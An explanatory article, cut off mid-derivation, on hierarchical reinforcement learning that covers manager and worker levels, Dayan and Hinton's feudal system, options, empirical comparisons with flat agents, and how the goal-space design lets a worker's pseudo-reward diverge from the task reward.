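# Manager and worker in hierarchical reinforcement learning: subgoals, pseudo-rewards and the misalignment between levels

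## How a manager and a worker divide a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels, and the simplest version has two. A manager sets a subgoal every so often, such as "reach the doorway", and a worker chooses the individual actions that should bring the agent there. The two levels learn from different signals. The manager learns from the task reward, which the environment gives for the task the designer wants done. The worker learns wholly or partly from a pseudo-reward, which the agent generates internally when the worker reaches the subgoal or gets closer to it. (Many papers call this intrinsic reward.)

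Dividing the task helps because the worker gets frequent feedback on short problems and the manager has only a few decisions to make. But the pseudo-reward that provides this feedback differs from the task reward, so the worker can earn a lot of pseudo-reward while the agent as a whole earns little task reward.

### States, actions and values

A robot moves around a floor of four rooms, the small grid that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* to study decisions at more than one time scale. Each room has two exits, each a single hallway cell shared with a neighbouring room. The state is the robot's cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the robot in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise, but the robot stays put if it would hit a wall. One cell is the goal, and any action taken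 there ends the attempt, or episode, with a reward of 1. All other rewards are zero.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sutton and colleagues set it to 0.9. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. If the robot never slipped and always took the shortest path, the goal cell would have value 1, a cell ten moves away about 0.35, and a cell twenty moves away about 0.12. A robot with these values could reach the goal by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

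All of this assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This holds for the robot because the cell it occupies determines what each action can do next.

The robot does not know the values at the start. Q-learning, the best-known way to learn them, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it nudges the estimate towards what the move revealed:

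$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves an estimate toward its target. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and $\alpha$ is 1/8. The first time the robot acts in the goal cell, the estimate there rises to 0.125. In the next episode, the move that brings the robot into the goal cell has a target of 0.9 × 0.125, so its estimate rises to about 0.014. Information about the goal spreads backwards by roughly one cell per episode, and the robot moves more or less at random in cells it hasn't yet reached. This is very slow on a large floor, which is one of the main reasons for adding a second level.

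### What each level learns from

The worker needs a goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which takes a goal $g$ as an input alongside the state. Given "the hallway on the right", the same policy produces different moves from the same cell than it does given "the hallway below". Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, define a goal by three things: a description that the policy can take as input, a reward function, and a function that fixes how long the pursuit goes on. For the robot, the plainest reward function $r^g$ pays 1 on arrival at cell $g$ and 0 everywhere else. If the worker has $k$ steps, it learns to maximise

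$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{i}\, r^{g}(s_{t+i+1})$$

The sum does not include the task reward, so a worker trained on the sum heads for the hallway on the right whether the task's goal is beyond that hallway or in the cell next to the robot.

The manager's view is coarser. It picks a subgoal from its goal space (the set of subgoals it can express, here perhaps the four hallway cells), waits while the worker acts, and picks again. One decision therefore lasts several steps, and how many depends on the slips. A semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, is the standard model for choices of this kind. It keeps the Markov condition at the moments of decision: where the agent ends up, how much reward it gathers and how long it takes may depend only on the state in which the decision began and on what the manager chose. Q-learning carries over with one change. If the worker takes $k$ steps and collects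 discounted task reward $r$ on the way, the manager's update is

$$Q(s,g) \leftarrow Q(s,g) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^{k} \max_{g'} Q(s',g') - Q(s,g)\right]$$

The exponent makes slow subgoals cost more. A hallway eight steps away multiplies whatever comes after it by $0.9^8$, or about 0.43.

Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit of this by giving the robot eight ready-made policies, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. They first put the goal in a hallway cell and planned with value iteration, a method that repeatedly recomputes the value of every state from a known model of the moves. With single actions, accurate values spread one cell per pass, and most of the floor still had value zero after two passes. With the eight hallway policies, values spread room by room, and two passes were enough to find an optimal plan from every cell. They then moved the goal to the middle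 of a room. The hallway policies alone could not solve this task because they lead only to hallways. Adding the four single actions back made it solvable, and values were approximately correct across the floor by the fourth pass.

The results were similar when the robot learned by trial and error. The hallway policies got it to the goal much faster, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, a robot limited to these policies did worst in the long run, because it could only travel between hallways and reach the goal by accidentally slipping onto it. So even when the policies do exactly what they should, the top level can get stuck if it can't request the behavior the task needs.

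The SMDP view also has a drawback, which is that it commits the agent to each choice until the worker finishes. If the robot is heading for the right-hand hallway and slips three times towards the lower one, it may now be better to change plan. Sutton and colleagues proposed that at every step the agent should compare the values of continuing and of choosing afresh, and switch if choosing afresh is worth more. They proved that an agent that interrupts itself this way does at least as well as one that doesn't.

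Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, split the loss from commitment into two parts, one from how the agent runs and one from what it trained for. The split is useful because these are separate decisions. In their example, a small grid charges one point per step, so the return is minus the number of steps. A top-level policy trained to commit takes 12 steps on average when run with commitment, and 11 if it may choose again at every step. A policy trained from the start to choose again at every step takes 8, but 14 if it is forced to commit. Liu and Jing built the grid to make both losses visible, so the sizes of the losses are a poor guide to ordinary tasks. They also prove that in a two-level agent whose top level is optimal for committed running, choosing again at every step never lowers the return. With more levels the guarantee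 can fail, because the levels in between may be optimising rewards other than the one at the top.

### Dayan and Hinton's feudal system

Today's manager and worker descend from *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), which proposed learning at several resolutions of space and time simultaneously because learning time scales poorly with the size of the problem. Dayan and Hinton modelled their system on the feudal fiefdom because it is an extreme form of control. Each manager has absolute power over the level below, setting tasks and giving rewards and punishments as it sees fit. Its own super-manager controls it in the same way, and so on up to the top level. Only one sub-manager is active at each level at any time, so a manager chooses which task to set but not which sub-manager receives it.

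A sub-manager receives each command as part of its input and learns which behaviour earns reward when that command is present, so the commands do not need a meaning at the start. After training, "go south" means whatever the command makes the lower levels do.

Dayan and Hinton call one of the system's two principles reward hiding. It requires a manager to reward a sub-manager for obeying, "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". A sub-manager is therefore rewarded for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was a mistake and the larger goal is no nearer, and it gets nothing for missing the subgoal even if its blunder achieved what the manager wanted. In the four rooms, for example, a worker sent to the right-hand hallway gets no reward under this rule if it strays onto the goal of the whole task instead.

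Rewarding the worker for carrying out even unwise commands helps early in training, when the upper levels know nothing and their commands are close to random. If the worker's reward depended on whether those commands were wise, it would be learning from noise. Under reward hiding it learns to carry them out regardless, and Dayan and Hinton point out that the low levels can become quite competent before the system has achieved its top-level goal even once. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, uses the term more narrowly to mean that only the top manager sees the reward from the environment. The 1992 rule concerns what the worker is rewarded for, which is the sense that matters for the relation between the levels.

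Under the companion principle, information hiding, each manager receives information about the world only at the level of detail at which it makes choices. A sub-manager has no information about the task the super-manager set its manager, and the super-manager has none about how its manager carried out that task. A manager does need to be told when a task it set counts as done and the actual cost of doing it. Information hiding reduces the size of the learning problem, since a learner that distinguishes four regions has far less to learn than one that distinguishes a thousand cells.

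Dayan and Hinton tried the design on a maze with a U-shaped barrier and a goal in an unknown place. They divided the grid into quarters, then divided each quarter the same way until they reached single cells, and assigned a manager to every region at every level. A 32 by 32 grid takes five such divisions. A manager has five commands. Four are moves north, south, east or west to the neighbouring region of the same size. The fifth, written as an asterisk, means "search here", which is to look for the goal without leaving the present region. The top level covers the whole maze, so its only command is "search here". The bottom level, where a region is one cell, has only the four moves.

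Suppose the agent is in one of the northern quarters and the order from above is to go south. The manager of that quarter holds Q values for this order, which estimate the length of the path from each of its four sub-quarters to either of the two sub-quarters just across the southern border. It usually picks the command that looks best by these values. That command becomes part of the state for the next level down, which picks its own command, and finally the agent moves one cell. A manager regains control only when the agent crosses from one region to another at that manager's scale.

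The rule for learning is stricter than the rule for acting. When a move takes the agent across a boundary at some level, the system updates the Q values there, according to the length of the path, only if the managers at all lower levels had ordered that crossing. In Dayan and Hinton's phrase, super-managers should learn only from "the honest labour of sub-managers". In the four-room example, suppose the manager asks for the lower hallway but the worker goes through the right-hand one, next to the goal. An ordinary update would wrongly raise the value of asking for the lower hallway. The drawback of the stricter rule is that the manager learns nothing from what happens while the worker is disobeying. As expected, the system learned from the bottom up at first. Later the top levels caught up and began to lead, helped by having few states to tell apart.

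In the 32 by 32 maze, Dayan and Hinton compared their feudal system with standard one-step Q-learning by measuring the average number of steps to the goal over all possible test positions. The feudal system was slower at first, as many low-level actions were wasted while it learned not to order impossible moves or search in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster than Q-learning, which Dayan and Hinton attributed to better exploration. Once a high level decides that the goal is in another part of the maze, it can send the agent straight there. The same pattern recurred when they moved the goal. The lower levels could already navigate the maze, and the main delay was in learning to stop searching the old location. Across mazes of different sizes, the feudal system seemed to overtake Q-learning after fewer iterations as the task got harder.

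They also write that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters and that readers should interpret the results with care. The comparison covers only one family of mazes and one rival method, so it is better evidence that the mechanism works than of how much it helps.

Their other reservations have lasted longer than the result. The trained system made some plainly suboptimal moves. At one cell it went north where south would have been better, and Dayan and Hinton trace such errors to the way they had cut up the space. One can see how a cut might do this: the agent satisfies "go south" at any point along the border, and the nearest point need not be the best place from which to continue. (MAXQ, a later framework in which each subtask also learns by its own reward, is open to the same loss.)

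The design can also be wasteful, because every sub-manager has to learn every task its manager might set, including tasks that don't help with the current problem. The trained system could travel efficiently between quarters that no sensible route to the goal would connect. Dayan and Hinton concluded that the design suits settings where the task changes, because the unused skills may become useful later, and that it needs a natural way to divide up the states.

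Dayan and Hinton were more concerned about a consequence of information hiding. A manager that receives only the agent's current quarter is quick to train, but it can't distinguish the two sides of the barrier. "Go south" may take two steps from one cell of the quarter and a long detour from another, yet the manager's state is the same in both cases. Its problem is then no longer Markovian, because the future depends on details missing from that state, and they warn that this can make the problem insoluble. They hoped that a system by Moore and Atkeson, which detects such cases and switches to a finer resolution, would help.

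Dayan and Hinton describe independent work from the same period by Jameson, who tried two arrangements of a high-level and a low-level agent for balancing a pole. In the first, which is close to the feudal idea, the high-level agent issued target trajectories and the low-level agent learned from its squared error in following them. In the second, the reward was not hidden from the low-level agent, and both levels received the same reward from the world. With either arrangement, the agents learned to keep the pole up for long periods.

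### Subgoals and options

The hallway policies of Sutton and colleagues belong to the other main tradition. They call such a policy an option and define it by the states where it may start, the policy itself, and the probability that it stops in each state. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) still describes much the same arrangement, in which a controller selects an option and hands over control until the option ends. Whether designers write the options by hand or the agent learns them, the top level chooses from a list, whereas a feudal manager sends a description of a subgoal to a worker that can interpret many such descriptions. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says the main difference is that each option has its own sub-policy, while a goal-conditioned learner generalises from goals it has practised to goals it hasn't. In FeUdal Networks, for instance, a neural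 version of the feudal idea, the manager issues subgoals in a learned code. Murphy notes that some skills, such as driving in a circle, have no end state, so an option can express them but a subgoal can't. Murphy also holds that options can match the best single-level policy, while feudal training may fall short because its goals are local. The claim about options is right only if the list is rich enough, as the robot with only hallway policies shows. The two traditions also overlap. Klissarov and colleagues treat a goal as one way of naming an option, and an option trained on its own pseudo-reward can become misaligned with the task, just as a feudal worker can.

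### Three ways the levels come apart

The robot starts in the upper-left room, and the goal is in the middle of the lower-right room. The manager chooses hallway cells as subgoals, and the worker receives a reward of 1 for reaching each one. The agent can fail in three ways.

The subgoal may not help the task. For example, after the robot reaches the upper-right room, the manager may repeatedly send it back to the hallway it just came through and then forward again. The worker reaches each subgoal and collects its pseudo-reward, but the robot gets no closer to the goal. The manager's value estimates may be poor, or the goal space may lack a useful subgoal, because no hallway helps once the robot is in the same room as the goal.

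The worker may not reach the subgoal. For example, the manager may correctly choose the lower hallway, but the worker has had little practice from that corner of the room and runs out of time. If the worker is rewarded only for arriving, it receives nothing, so its reward reflects the failure. A pseudo-reward for getting closer can hide the failure. If that pseudo-reward is based on reducing straight-line distance, the worker can collect a lot of it by pressing up against the wall nearest the hallway, without ever going through.

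The worker may reach the subgoal in a way that harms the task. Suppose part of the floor is wet and the task reward subtracts 1 for every wet cell the robot enters. A six-step path to the hallway crosses two wet cells, and a dry path takes ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring slips, the worker's return is about 0.59 for the wet path and 0.39 for the dry one, so it learns to take the wet path. The manager's task reward includes the two lost points, so the manager can learn to choose a different hallway. But it can't specify the dry path to the same hallway unless its goal space has a way to express that.

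Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding covers cases where the manager sets the wrong subgoal or the worker misses it, but not harm the worker does on the way. Their maze hardly raised this issue, because only path length mattered and every level was trying to keep the path short. If the task reward includes anything the pseudo-reward leaves out, such as damage, energy use or the safety of bystanders, a worker can obey every command and still do harm.

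A mistaken subgoal and a harmful route both produce high pseudo-reward and low task reward, but they need different fixes. Training the manager more or giving it a larger goal space may stop the pacing between hallways. Neither change will teach the worker to walk around the water, because the worker's reward does not depend on water.

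## Deciding whether the task needs two levels

In a Markov decision process such as the four rooms, some policy that picks each action directly from the state is optimal, so a manager and a worker can't do better than the best single policy. A flat agent has a single policy of this kind and no manager. Adding a second level is therefore worthwhile only if it helps the agent learn. An agent with two levels may find a good policy sooner than a flat agent, or find one where a flat agent would not.

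### What a second level should buy

One expected benefit of two levels is shorter credit assignment, the process of tracing a reward back to the decisions that earned it. In a 1,000-step task with a subgoal every 10 steps, the manager makes 100 decisions, and each of the worker's problems lasts 10 steps. With one-step Q-learning, the value of a reward at the end has to pass back through 1,000 estimates in a flat agent but only 100 in the manager.

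A flat agent can get part of this benefit by using multi-step returns. Instead of updating its estimate from one reward and the next state, it adds up $n$ rewards before relying on another estimate:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^{n} \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

With $n = 10$, the news again passes through only 100 estimates, although the agent still has 1,000 actions to choose.

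Two levels should also help the agent explore in longer strides. An agent that takes 1,000 one-unit steps in independent random directions typically ends up about 32 units from its starting point (the square root of 1,000). If it keeps each direction for 10 steps, it takes 100 strides of 10 units and typically ends up about 100 units away. A manager that picks subgoals at random produces these longer strides if the worker can reach the subgoals.

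Finally, the worker's skills may be reusable, as they were when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal in their maze. A comparison on a single task can't reveal this benefit.

### Separating exploration from training

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested which of the claimed benefits the hierarchical agents of the time actually delivered. They set out four hypotheses:

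- H1: Training is faster because rewards travel back over fewer, longer decisions.
- H2: Exploration is better because the agent sticks with each choice for several steps.
- H3: Training is easier because the manager learns values for meaningful choices, such as positions, rather than for joint torques.
- H4: Exploration is better because random variation among positions is more useful than random variation among torques.

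Their four tasks use a simulated four-legged robot. In AntMaze it walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush it pushes a block aside to reach the target, and in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze it pushes a small block to a target. Each agent had 10 million steps of experience. The two-level agents were HIRO, whose worker earns more pseudo-reward the closer it gets to a requested position; a variant of HIRO with relabelled goals; and an options agent whose lower-level policies all learn from the task reward. Two-level agents could do well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress, even with multi-step returns.

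HIRO's manager normally picks a subgoal every 10 steps, and this interval affects both how the agent collects experience and how the manager learns from it. Nachum and colleagues then varied the interval separately for each. For learning, an interval of one step did badly on AntMaze and AntPush, but above one step, longer intervals had no consistent advantage. For collecting experience, longer intervals tended to help on every task except AntMaze. Even with an interval of one step, HIRO often made progress where flat agents had made none, so the interval alone couldn't explain HIRO's advantage over them.

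The next test trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, using 70% of its own experience and 30% of HIRO's as the training mix. The shadow agent therefore benefited from HIRO's exploration without having its two-level structure. With three-step returns, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on AntMaze. This result counts against H3, because the shadow agent learned values for joint torques.

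They also built two agents that explore without a manager by following one policy for several steps at a time. Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the task reward and another to reach random positions. At regular intervals it picks one of them to follow, choosing the task policy with probability 0.8. Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task reward and switches between them at random. Each agent matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble fell short on AntPush.

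Nachum and colleagues concluded that exploration (H2 and H4) accounts for most of the benefit on these tasks, and that H1 matters only because it brings in multi-step returns. They tested a small set of designs, gave the agents a well-chosen goal space (the robot's relative position) and did not test transfer to new tasks. Their substitutes for a hierarchy also keep some of its parts. Explore & Exploit contains a goal-conditioned policy, and both substitutes did worse when their policies shared one network.

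### When the agent cannot explore

If a second level helped only with exploration, it would add little for an agent that never explores. Offline reinforcement learning can test this, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which agents learn offline to reach any given goal state, and compared five flat methods with a two-level method called HIQL.

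HIQL learns one value function, which estimates how quickly the agent can get from a state to a goal, and derives both levels from it. The manager learns to choose states a fixed number of steps ahead that bring the agent closer to the final goal, and the worker learns actions that bring the agent closer to the chosen state. A flat method called GCIVL learns the same kind of value function but derives a single policy from it. Comparing the two methods comes closest to isolating the effect of the second level.

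The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five goals per task. Training lasted 1 million gradient steps, or 500,000 for the task in which the agent sees only images.

| Task | HIQL (two levels) | GCIVL (flat) | Best flat method |
|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large-navigate | 91 | 16 | 83 (CRL) |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 65 | 0 | 16 (CRL) |
| humanoidmaze-giant-navigate | 12 | 0 | 3 (CRL) |
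| pointmaze-giant-navigate | 46 | 0 | 68 (QRL) |
| antmaze-teleport-navigate | 42 | 39 | 53 (CRL) |
| cube-double-play | 6 | 36 | 40 (GCIQL) |
| puzzle-3x3-play | 12 | 6 | 95 (GCIQL) |
| visual-puzzle-3x3-play | 73 | 21 | 21 (GCIVL) |

The second level makes a large difference in most of the mazes, so exploration can't be the whole explanation. The results with a robot arm are harder to interpret. In puzzle-3x3, where the arm presses buttons to produce a colour pattern, HIQL scores 12%, GCIQL 95% and GCIVL 6%. The gap between HIQL and GCIQL is more likely due to the value function than to the second level, since GCIQL also learns values for individual actions and HIQL doesn't. In cube-double, where the arm moves two blocks, GCIVL does much better than HIQL, so the second level probably does hurt there.

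The teleport maze contains holes that send the ant to a random exit, and one of the three exits is a dead end. HIQL's value function is too optimistic when outcomes depend on luck. HIQL succeeds 42% of the time in this maze, compared with 91% in an ordinary maze of the same size, and does worse than the flat method CRL.

*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) points out that multi-step returns can't explain HIQL's gains either, because HIQL learns its values from one-step targets. The paper offers two other explanations. The first is that distant goals make it hard to tell good actions from bad. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Wasting one step lowers the value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only about 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. Small errors in the learned values easily exceed the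 smaller difference. A worker with a nearby subgoal only has to detect the larger one.

To test this, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy that judged each action by how well it served a nearby subgoal. It reached 55% on antmaze-large-navigate, compared with 16% for GCIVL and 90% for a version of HIQL. Because a gap remained, they turned to the other explanation, which concerns the data. A recorded action is much more likely to be good for reaching a state that came soon afterwards than for reaching a distant goal, so a short-range policy has many good examples to learn from.

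Their method, SAW, uses both ideas to train a flat policy. It first trains a short-range policy on nearby goals. It then trains the final policy to act as the short-range policy would if given a subgoal from the recorded data, with more weight on subgoals that make more progress towards the final goal. No manager generates subgoals, and only the flat policy runs at test time. SAW scored 73% on antmaze-giant-navigate (HIQL scored 65%), 35% on humanoidmaze-giant-navigate (HIQL 12%) and 40% on cube-double-play (HIQL 6%). On humanoidmaze-large-navigate they scored about the same, with SAW at 46% and HIQL at 49%. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) also builds on HIQL to distil a hierarchy into a flat policy.

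Researchers disagree on whether to remove the manager or improve it. In Zhou and Kao's tests, HIQL failed when its manager had to predict subgoals as full observations, so HIQL needs compressed codes. But SAW did worse in the giant mazes when its short-range policy used the same codes. In *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2026) also see ineffective subgoals as a weakness of methods like HIQL, but they keep both levels and replace the policies with more expressive ones. They report strong results on OGBench.

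### Longer tasks and more data

Standard offline datasets contain only a few million transitions (single recorded steps), so flat agents might catch up with more data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to 1 billion transitions on four of OGBench's hardest tasks: arranging eight cubes, solving puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and walking a humanoid through the giant maze. Four flat methods were trained for 5 million steps each. None solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the eight-cube task. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not close the gap. The same methods generally scaled well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that task length was the obstacle.

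Park and colleagues distinguish two ways a long task makes learning harder. First, errors build up in the values because each one-step target relies on another estimate. They demonstrated this on a simulated combination lock, a row of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, an agent trained with 64-step targets had much smaller value errors than one trained with one-step targets, and its performance fell more slowly as the lock got longer. Second, the policy can be harder to learn. Even with perfect values, the right next action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment, and a single network has to learn that mapping.

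The remedies worked on different tasks. Adding multi-step returns to a flat agent greatly improved its results on many of them. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on others, including the eight cubes, where agents without that split struggled to succeed at all. The team's own method, SHARSA, does both. Its manager proposes several subgoals by imitating the data and picks the one with the highest learned value, and its worker imitates the recorded actions that led to such subgoals. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all. The conditions were favourable because agents received exact states instead of images, and goal descriptions contained only the relevant details.

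The eight-cube result is good evidence that some tasks benefit from a two-level policy. It doesn't show whether the manager is still needed after training, because Park and colleagues did not test a method like SAW. With three cubes and the smaller standard dataset, SAW succeeds only 4% of the time and HIQL 3%.

Slow training long prevented comparisons at this scale for agents that collect their own experience. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, built a two-level agent, SOL, that processes 43,000 steps per second on the dungeon game NetHack. A flat agent reached 50,000, and a public implementation of HIRO reached 55. At HIRO's speed, SOL's 30 billion training steps would take about 17 years.

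SOL's manager learns from the task reward and chooses which option to run and for how long. Each option has its own reward, which on NetHack was the change in score for one and the change in health for the other. Henaff and colleagues compared SOL with a flat agent and a two-level agent, both trained on the task reward alone, and with a flat agent trained on a weighted sum of the task and option rewards. After 30 billion steps, these three agents had similar scores, while SOL was ahead and still improving. Adding the health reward didn't help the flat agent because fighting lowers health, so the reward discouraged fighting in general. SOL's manager can switch to the health option when the agent needs to heal.

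Flat agents solved all the existing layouts in PointMaze, a set of standard mazes, when they trained for long enough. Henaff and colleagues therefore designed a G-shaped maze in which the agent starts close to the goal but behind a wall, and has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. SOL succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other agents never did.

They built that maze to be hard for flat agents, and they chose most of the option rewards by hand. In two small NetHack-style tasks, SOL also worked with option rewards it learned automatically, though it took longer to reach similar final results. But the main comparison includes nothing comparable to Explore & Exploit or Switching Ensemble, so better exploration could still account for part of SOL's advantage.

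### A procedure for choosing

The designer should start with flat agents and give each one the data and compute that a two-level agent would get:

1. Train a plain flat agent on the task reward until its results level off. On the standard PointMazes this was enough.
2. Add multi-step returns and try several lengths. Three steps worked best for Nachum and colleagues, but longer returns may suit longer tasks. If the data are fixed, long returns work well only where the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over those steps.
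3. If the agent collects its own experience, add exploration in long strides, for example with Switching Ensemble. If the data are fixed, try a flat policy trained from a short-range one, as in SAW.
4. If there are useful pseudo-rewards for a worker, give a flat agent a weighted sum of these and the task reward, and tune the weights.

If all of these fall short, the next step is to build the two-level agent and train a flat shadow agent partly on the experience that agent collects. If the shadow agent performs as well as the two-level agent, the hierarchy was useful mainly for exploration, and the designer can deploy the flat policy without the manager.

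The case for two levels is strongest when flat agents stop improving despite more data and larger networks, yet solve a shorter version of the same task. It is also strong when the task needs behaviours with conflicting rewards, such as fighting and healing, and no fixed weighting of those rewards produces both. Reusing the worker is another good reason, but it needs a separate test, which trains a new manager on a second task with the worker fixed and compares the amount of training needed with that of a flat agent trained from scratch. A two-level agent trained only on the task reward is less promising. Henaff and colleagues found no gain from one, and note that Option-Critic, an earlier agent of this kind, showed its benefits mainly in transfer to new tasks.

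A second level also adds ways to fail, including the misalignments between manager and worker seen in the four rooms. As the worker learns, the same subgoal starts to produce different behaviour, so the manager's past experience becomes misleading. In some earlier options agents, the manager learned to choose a new option at every step, which removed the benefit of longer decisions. A fault in the manager, the worker or the pseudo-reward could cause a low task reward, so the designer should keep separate records of subgoals, success at reaching them and task reward, starting with the first training run.

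## Choosing what the manager may ask for

A manager can only request what its goal space can describe. A goal space comes with a function $f$ that turns each state into a description, and the worker's pseudo-reward depends on how well the description of the state it reaches matches the goal $g$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form, the negative distance between the two:

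$$r_t = -\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - g_t \rVert$$

If $f$ gives two states the same description, the worker earns the same pseudo-reward in both, even if one is worth far more to the task. The choice of $f$ therefore determines which differences between states the worker can ignore.

### A robot that drops its parcel

A robot has to carry a parcel across a building, and its manager can only ask for x-y positions. The worker earns a pseudo-reward of 1 when it reaches each position. It can walk there in eight steps without dropping the parcel, or jog in five steps and drop the parcel 40% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worker's return is about 0.66 for jogging and 0.48 for walking, so it learns to jog. On a route with three subgoals, the worker earns the full pseudo-reward on every leg, but the parcel arrives only about 22% of the time.

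The worker may see the parcel through its camera, but, as with the wet floor, its reward doesn't depend on the parcel. If the robot drops the parcel, the manager can send the robot back to it, but can't set picking it up as a subgoal.

The designer could add a third coordinate, which is 1 if the robot is holding the parcel and 0 otherwise. If the worker earns its reward only when all three coordinates match, the expected return from jogging falls to about 0.39, and the worker learns to walk. With a distance-based reward, the units matter too. If positions are in metres, the worker is penalised no more for arriving without the parcel than for stopping one metre short with it.

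### States, coordinates, codes and sentences

The most complete goal space is the full state space. The manager can ask for any situation, and $f$ leaves nothing out. But the manager also has to specify details that don't matter, such as the angle of every joint, and many of the combinations it might choose are impossible. The worker loses pseudo-reward for every detail it fails to match, so it may work on its posture when only its position matters. If the agent observes camera images, the manager has to produce a whole target image.

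Hand-picked coordinates avoid this by keeping only a few features, typically waypoints for navigation or object poses for a robot arm. The worker can then vary everything else freely, as the jogging robot does. But the designer needs to know in advance which features matter, and these may change with the task. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) tested several fixed sets of features on simulated walking robots and reported that the best set differed significantly between tasks.

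A learned code is a short list of numbers or symbols that a neural network computes from the state. The manager can express whatever differences the network's training preserved. The worker can neglect the rest, just as with hand-picked coordinates, but the designer may not know what the rest includes. (FeUdal Networks also uses learned codes, but its manager asks for a direction in the code space, not a point.)

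A manager that uses natural language can ask for objects, relations and actions that nobody listed in advance. But a sentence usually leaves out exact distances, timing and manner, and how the worker fills these in depends on its training. Suppose a worker holding a parcel is told to "go to the door". If it learned by copying people, it may carry the parcel carefully because they did. If it learned from a pseudo-reward for reaching the door, it has no incentive to be careful unless the reward also depends on the parcel's condition.

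### What an unnecessary coordinate costs

Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) found in *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design* that including everything that might matter can cause problems, just as leaving things out can. They started with goals known to work for a simulated robot arm, the x, y and z coordinates of a target, and altered them in three ways. They rotated the axes by 45 degrees, so that two of the numbers each mixed two coordinates. They added a little random noise. They also appended a fourth number that was always zero, to imitate an unused dimension in a learned code. They tried every combination of these changes as well.

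The arm had to move its gripper to a target or carry an object there. Dwiel and colleagues trained a flat goal-reaching agent, HER, and a two-level agent, HAC, whose manager set subgoals in the altered coordinates. Rotation had no effect on either. Noise made the flat agent learn more slowly but hardly affected the two-level agent. The extra zero made no difference to the flat agent, but it stopped the two-level agent from learning. HAC converged after 10 epochs (rounds of training) without the zero and had not converged after 100 with it.

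Dwiel and colleagues think the manager caused the failure. It had to choose a value for the fourth number, but the worker could only achieve zero. To check this, they removed the extra number from the task's own goal but kept it in the subgoals, and HAC still failed in all 10 runs. Penalising the manager for unreachable subgoals and relabelling its past choices with what the worker had actually reached was not enough to prevent this.

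The experiment covers two fairly simple tasks and one two-level algorithm, so the size of the effect may differ for other agents. But it suggests that the coordinate for holding the parcel has a drawback, because the manager has to learn when it can sensibly ask for each value.

### A bound on the lost task value

*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) derives a limit on how much task value an agent can lose because of its goal space. The loss is the difference in value between the best manager restricted to that goal space and a manager that could order any behaviour.

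Suppose the manager chooses every $c$ steps, and let $\Pi$ be the set of all behaviours the worker could follow for $c$ steps. When the worker receives goal $g$ in state $s$, it follows one of these behaviours, written $\Psi(s,g)$. An unrestricted manager can pick anything in $\Pi$, but the real one can only pick from what $\Psi$ produces. If $V^{*}$ and $V^{\text{hier}}$ are the values, in task reward, of the best policies available to each, the loss is the largest gap over all states:

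$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{s}\left[V^{*}(s) - V^{\text{hier}}(s)\right]$$

Now let $\varphi(s,\pi)$ be a function that picks a goal meant to reproduce the effects of behaviour $\pi$. The mismatch after $k$ steps is

$$\epsilon_k(s,\pi) = D_{\text{TV}}\big(P_{\pi}(s_{t+k} \mid s),\; P_{\Psi(s,\varphi(s,\pi))}(s_{t+k} \mid s)\big)$$

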